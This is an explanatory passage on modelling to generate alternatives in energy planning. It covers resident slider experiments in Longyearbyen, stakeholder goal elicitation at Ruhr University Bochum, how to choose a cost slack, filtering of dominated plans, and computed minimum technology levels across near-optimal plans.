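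The researchers had already computed 56,050 energy systems that cost up to 125% more than the cheapest. Residents used five sliders to set spending on wind power, solar power, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. Each time someone moved a slider, the software recalculated how far the others could move without making the system infeasible or too expensive. A display showed seven results, including total cost, emissions and vulnerability to disruption. The software averaged the results of close neighbours for designs between the computed ones. Unlike the radiotherapy sliders, which move along the Pareto front, these could also reach dominated designs.

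| Extra cost above the cheapest system | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Design that residents submitted | 91% | 81% |
| Amount they called acceptable afterwards | 15% | 26% |

Residents could name the results they had prioritised. They most often named emissions (69%), followed by vulnerability (49%) and the price of electricity (47%), while only 25% named total cost. The sliders let residents pursue their priorities. On average, those who prioritised a result did better on it than those who didn't, except for the price of heat. Those who cared about the view spent less on wind turbines and more on solar panels.

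The gap between 91% and 15% is harder to interpret. Economists often infer what people value from what they choose instead of what they say, an approach called revealed preference. This is reasonable when people have to live with their choices, because exaggerating a preference would leave them worse off. Nobody in Longyearbyen had to pay for the system on the screen, so setting a slider was more like answering another survey question than buying something.

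Vågerö and colleagues offer several explanations. The Norwegian government heavily subsidises the settlement, so some residents may have assumed they wouldn't pay. A percentage on a screen may also feel less real than a household bill. Everyone also started from the same arbitrary design, which could have biased their answers in the same direction.

The design of the tool may have contributed too, because most of the available systems were expensive. As a rough calculation, suppose the range of every slider grows in proportion to the extra cost allowed. With five sliders, the share of designs that cost at most $s$ per cent extra is then

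$$\left(\frac{s}{125}\right)^5$$

and half of all designs cost at least 109% extra. Someone who picked a design at random and ignored cost completely would typically end up not far above the residents' median of 91%. A tool with an upper limit of 30% would have produced a much lower median from the same people.

The displayed price of electricity may also have misled them. It was a shadow price, the cost of supplying one more unit once the main equipment was in place, so it excluded the cost of building that equipment. Buying more solar panels could therefore lower the displayed price while raising the total cost. This might be why nearly half of the residents prioritised cheap electricity yet chose such expensive systems.

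So the 91% is poor evidence of what residents would pay. The 15% isn't reliable either, since residents gave it as a general figure and may not have known what a system at that price would be like. A better test would show each resident their own bill beside the sliders, as the researchers suggest, and then offer a choice between the submitted design and the best one available for 15% extra. Until then, the choices are better evidence of which improvements people want than of how much they would spend on them.

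### Stakeholders' goals in Bochum

The Longyearbyen researchers chose the seven results themselves. For example, they gave import dependence half the weight in their vulnerability score and measured the effect on the view by wind turbine capacity. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) first asked people for their goals, then used the answers to steer the search.

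They studied the campus of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, which uses as much energy as about 12,000 households and has to stop emitting greenhouse gases by 2045. They interviewed 16 people, including managers, students, staff and a climate campaigner. Interviewees brainstormed goals and also saw a master list, which was sensible because Bond, Carlson and Keeney found that people forget many of their goals. This produced 11 measures, from investment cost to the number of lorries crossing the campus.

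For most measures, the researchers identified the technologies that raise each one most and those that raise it least. The software then maximised and minimised each group in turn. Lorry traffic, for instance, depends on a boiler that burns wood pellets and a plant that burns biological waste, so minimising those two produces plans with few lorries. The researchers repeated the search with slacks of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Each level gave 138 plans, for a total of 691 including the cheapest plan.

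This steering produced a clearly wider range of results for investment cost, staff, technical difficulty and space on campus than varying one technology at a time did. It made little difference to the range on the other measures. It also produced some plans with equipment that would never run, because the software was maximising capacity and still had slack to use.

In a second round of interviews, 12 people said how much each measure mattered to them. Two of them answered jointly, which left 11 sets of preferences. Most rejected the idea that a good result on one measure can fully make up for a bad result on another, so Bergup and colleagues scored each plan with a formula that penalises very bad results:

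$$V = \left(\sum_j w_j v_j^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

Here $v_j$ is the plan's result on measure $j$, rescaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and $w_j$ is the measure's weight. With $\gamma = 1$, the score is an ordinary weighted sum. If two measures have equal weight, a weighted sum gives a plan with results of 1 and 0.1 a score of 0.55, which is higher than the 0.5 for a plan with 0.5 on both. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the value used in the study, the uneven plan's score falls to 0.36, while the even plan's stays at 0.5.

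The cheapest plan ranked between 50th and 200th, depending on whose preferences the researchers used. It was among the best tenth of plans for three of the 11 people, and no plan was in the best tenth for everyone. Yet the plans in every top tenth used a deep geothermal plant and the waste heat from the university's data centre at full capacity. People disagreed mainly about whether to supply the rest of the heat with electric heat pumps or by burning biological fuels.

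A rank of 200th still puts the cheapest plan in the best 30%, and Bergup and colleagues found that several plans had similarly high scores for each person. The set also contained some identical plans, because different groupings sometimes led to the same search. A better plan that appears five times pushes the cheapest one down five places.

The ranks come from a formula that uses participants' answers, so they are only as good as those answers. One participant declined to weight the environmental measures. Another gave energy diversity no weight, reasoning that more kinds of equipment would need more staff. The researchers recommend a joint workshop where people could discuss the trade-offs behind their disagreements. It could also show whether participants like the plans that the formula ranked first.

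Asking people about their goals first didn't get every goal into the model. Several participants named technical reliability as important, but the energy model didn't represent it, so the researchers couldn't search for more reliable plans or rank plans by reliability.

### How much slack to allow

The analyst has to choose the slack, and the choice is largely arbitrary. With emissions capped at 8 kilotonnes, a slack of 9% leaves the town's council with B alone, 10% adds E, and 20% adds C. Many energy studies use 10%. In Bochum the researchers went up to 30%, citing Trutnevyte for the view that this is generally acceptable. But part of the cost gap she found in Britain may be visible only in hindsight, so we can't infer from it what people would knowingly pay.

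The plans that a percentage slack allows also depend on which costs the analyst counts. Suppose every plan needs the same new heating pipes for 20 million, and the analyst includes them and raises the budget to match. B then costs 30 million, E 31 million and C 32 million. A slack of 10% now allows C as well as E, although the cost differences between the plans haven't changed. Stating the slack in money avoids this. A council willing to spend up to an extra million on goals other than cost and emissions will get B and E whether or not the pipes are counted.

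If there are several objectives, the analyst can give each its own slack. The best feasible values are 6 million for cost and 3 kilotonnes for emissions, so including E would require a slack of 83% on cost and 167% on emissions. Only B and E of the town's five plans fall within those limits, but in a model with thousands of possible plans, many could.

### Different in ways that matter

MGA can easily produce more plans than people can use. Bergup and colleagues report that stakeholders in an earlier study of the Bochum campus found the large set of plans hard to interpret. Lombardi and Pfenninger propose showing people a first set, asking which plans they like, and then generating more like those. They tested this with assumed preferences, not those of real people.

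Many of the differences may also be unimportant. Moving ten solar panels from the school roof to the library roof produces a different plan but changes little else. Van de Laar proposes a filter that treats every decision variable as an objective, because each investment may face its own political or social constraints. The filter removes a plan if another plan is better on every variable. If less of everything is better, it removes any plan that would build more of every item than E. It would keep the plan that moves the ten panels, because that plan puts fewer panels on the school roof. The filter therefore removes wasteful plans, but it doesn't measure whether the remaining differences matter to anyone.

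MGA can only vary decisions that are in the model, however much slack it is allowed. Some residents of Longyearbyen wanted to go back to coal, which the researchers had excluded because of Norway's climate targets. Others wanted nuclear power or lower energy use, and the tool had no slider for either. In Bochum, people suggested using heat from a nearby sewage works, but the researchers had no cost data for it. If the town's engineers never consider a site outside the town, MGA can't produce plan E. People's comments on the plans may still reveal a missing option, as they did in Longyearbyen, but an engineer then has to add it to the model.

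### Requirements that appear on sight

Sometimes people can't state a requirement until they see a plan that breaks it. Neuvonen, Wildemeersch and Vilkkumaa (2023), in *Supporting strategy selection in multiobjective decision problems under uncertainty and hidden requirements*, call such requirements hidden. Their method reduces the Pareto front to a handful of plans that people can inspect one by one. They tested it on a model of COVID-19 in an imaginary country of 100 million people, aiming to limit both deaths and economic damage. The options were six types of policy built from lockdowns, testing and contact tracing.

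| Step | Plans left |
|---|---|
| Find 60 Pareto optimal plans for each type of policy | 360 |
| Drop plans with more than a 10% risk of overloading intensive care | 230 |
| Drop plans that a plan of another type dominates | 74 |
| Group plans with similar decisions and keep one from each group | 10 |

The order matters. If the researchers had compared the types first, they could have rejected a safer plan in favour of a fragile one, then rejected the fragile one too.

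The final step resembles MGA because it looks for differences in what people would do rather than in the scores. The researchers suppose that a decision maker looks at charts of the ten plans, rejects any that keep switching between strict and loose rules, and picks three to examine closely. Of these, a long lockdown limits deaths to 920 but halves economic output. Mass testing leads to about 22,000 deaths with output at 93%, and a mixture of mild lockdowns and accurate tests leads to about 86,000 deaths with output at 97%.

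The mass testing plan's scores don't show that it would quarantine many healthy people. The tests are only 85% accurate, so 15% of the healthy people who take one test positive and go into quarantine. Neuvonen and colleagues call this "lockdown by testing" and warn that a loss of public trust could make the plan unworkable. A minister might never think to list avoiding this as a requirement, but would probably object after seeing a chart of who was in quarantine.

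The minister would see that chart only if the plan was one of the ten. The method groups plans by the correlation between their decisions over time, which compares the pattern of the rules but not their strictness. Two lockdowns that tighten and loosen on the same dates count as identical even if one is twice as strict. If strictness is the hidden requirement, the grouping may have removed the acceptable plan.

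The main difference from MGA is that this method drops dominated plans, so it would never show plan E to the town. It works when a plan on the front happens to meet the hidden requirement. MGA can find plans off the front, but it also produces many that have no advantage anyone cares about. There is little evidence for either method. The minister in the COVID-19 case is imaginary, so the case demonstrates the procedure without testing whether it helps real people choose.

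### What all the near-optimal plans share

Dubois and Ernst (2021), in *Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems*, avoid long lists of plans by asking what every near-optimal plan has in common. For any group of items $G$, such as all the solar panels, the software finds the smallest total that a near-optimal plan can contain:

$$c^* = \min \sum_{i \in G} x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) \le (1+s)\, f^*, \quad x \text{ feasible}$$

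Every near-optimal plan then includes at least $c^*$ of that group. If $c^*$ is zero, a plan can leave out the group entirely and stay within the slack. This helps check claims that a country "needs" a technology. Lombardi and colleagues complain that people often call bioenergy necessary merely because it appears in the cheapest plan.

Dubois and Ernst applied the method to Europe's electricity grid in 2050, with carbon dioxide emissions 99% below 1990 levels. The cheapest plan triples transmission capacity. By computing the minimum for slacks from 0% to 20%, they could separate the new lines that every plan within the slack requires from those that are merely part of the cheapest plan.

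These minimums are more reliable than patterns in a sample. In Bochum, all the top-ranked plans among the 691 included the geothermal plant, but a plan the search missed might do equally well without it. A computed minimum applies to every near-optimal plan in the model, including those nobody has generated, but not to plans outside the model. More slack can lower the minimum but never raise it.

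In the town, with a slack of 10%, both B and E include 10 megawatts of gas and 2 of solar panels, but neither site for the gas plant is necessary. If the council raises the slack to 20%, plan C also qualifies, which lowers the minimum for gas to 3 megawatts but leaves the minimum for solar at 2. The council could therefore order 2 megawatts of panels now while residents continue to debate the gas plant.
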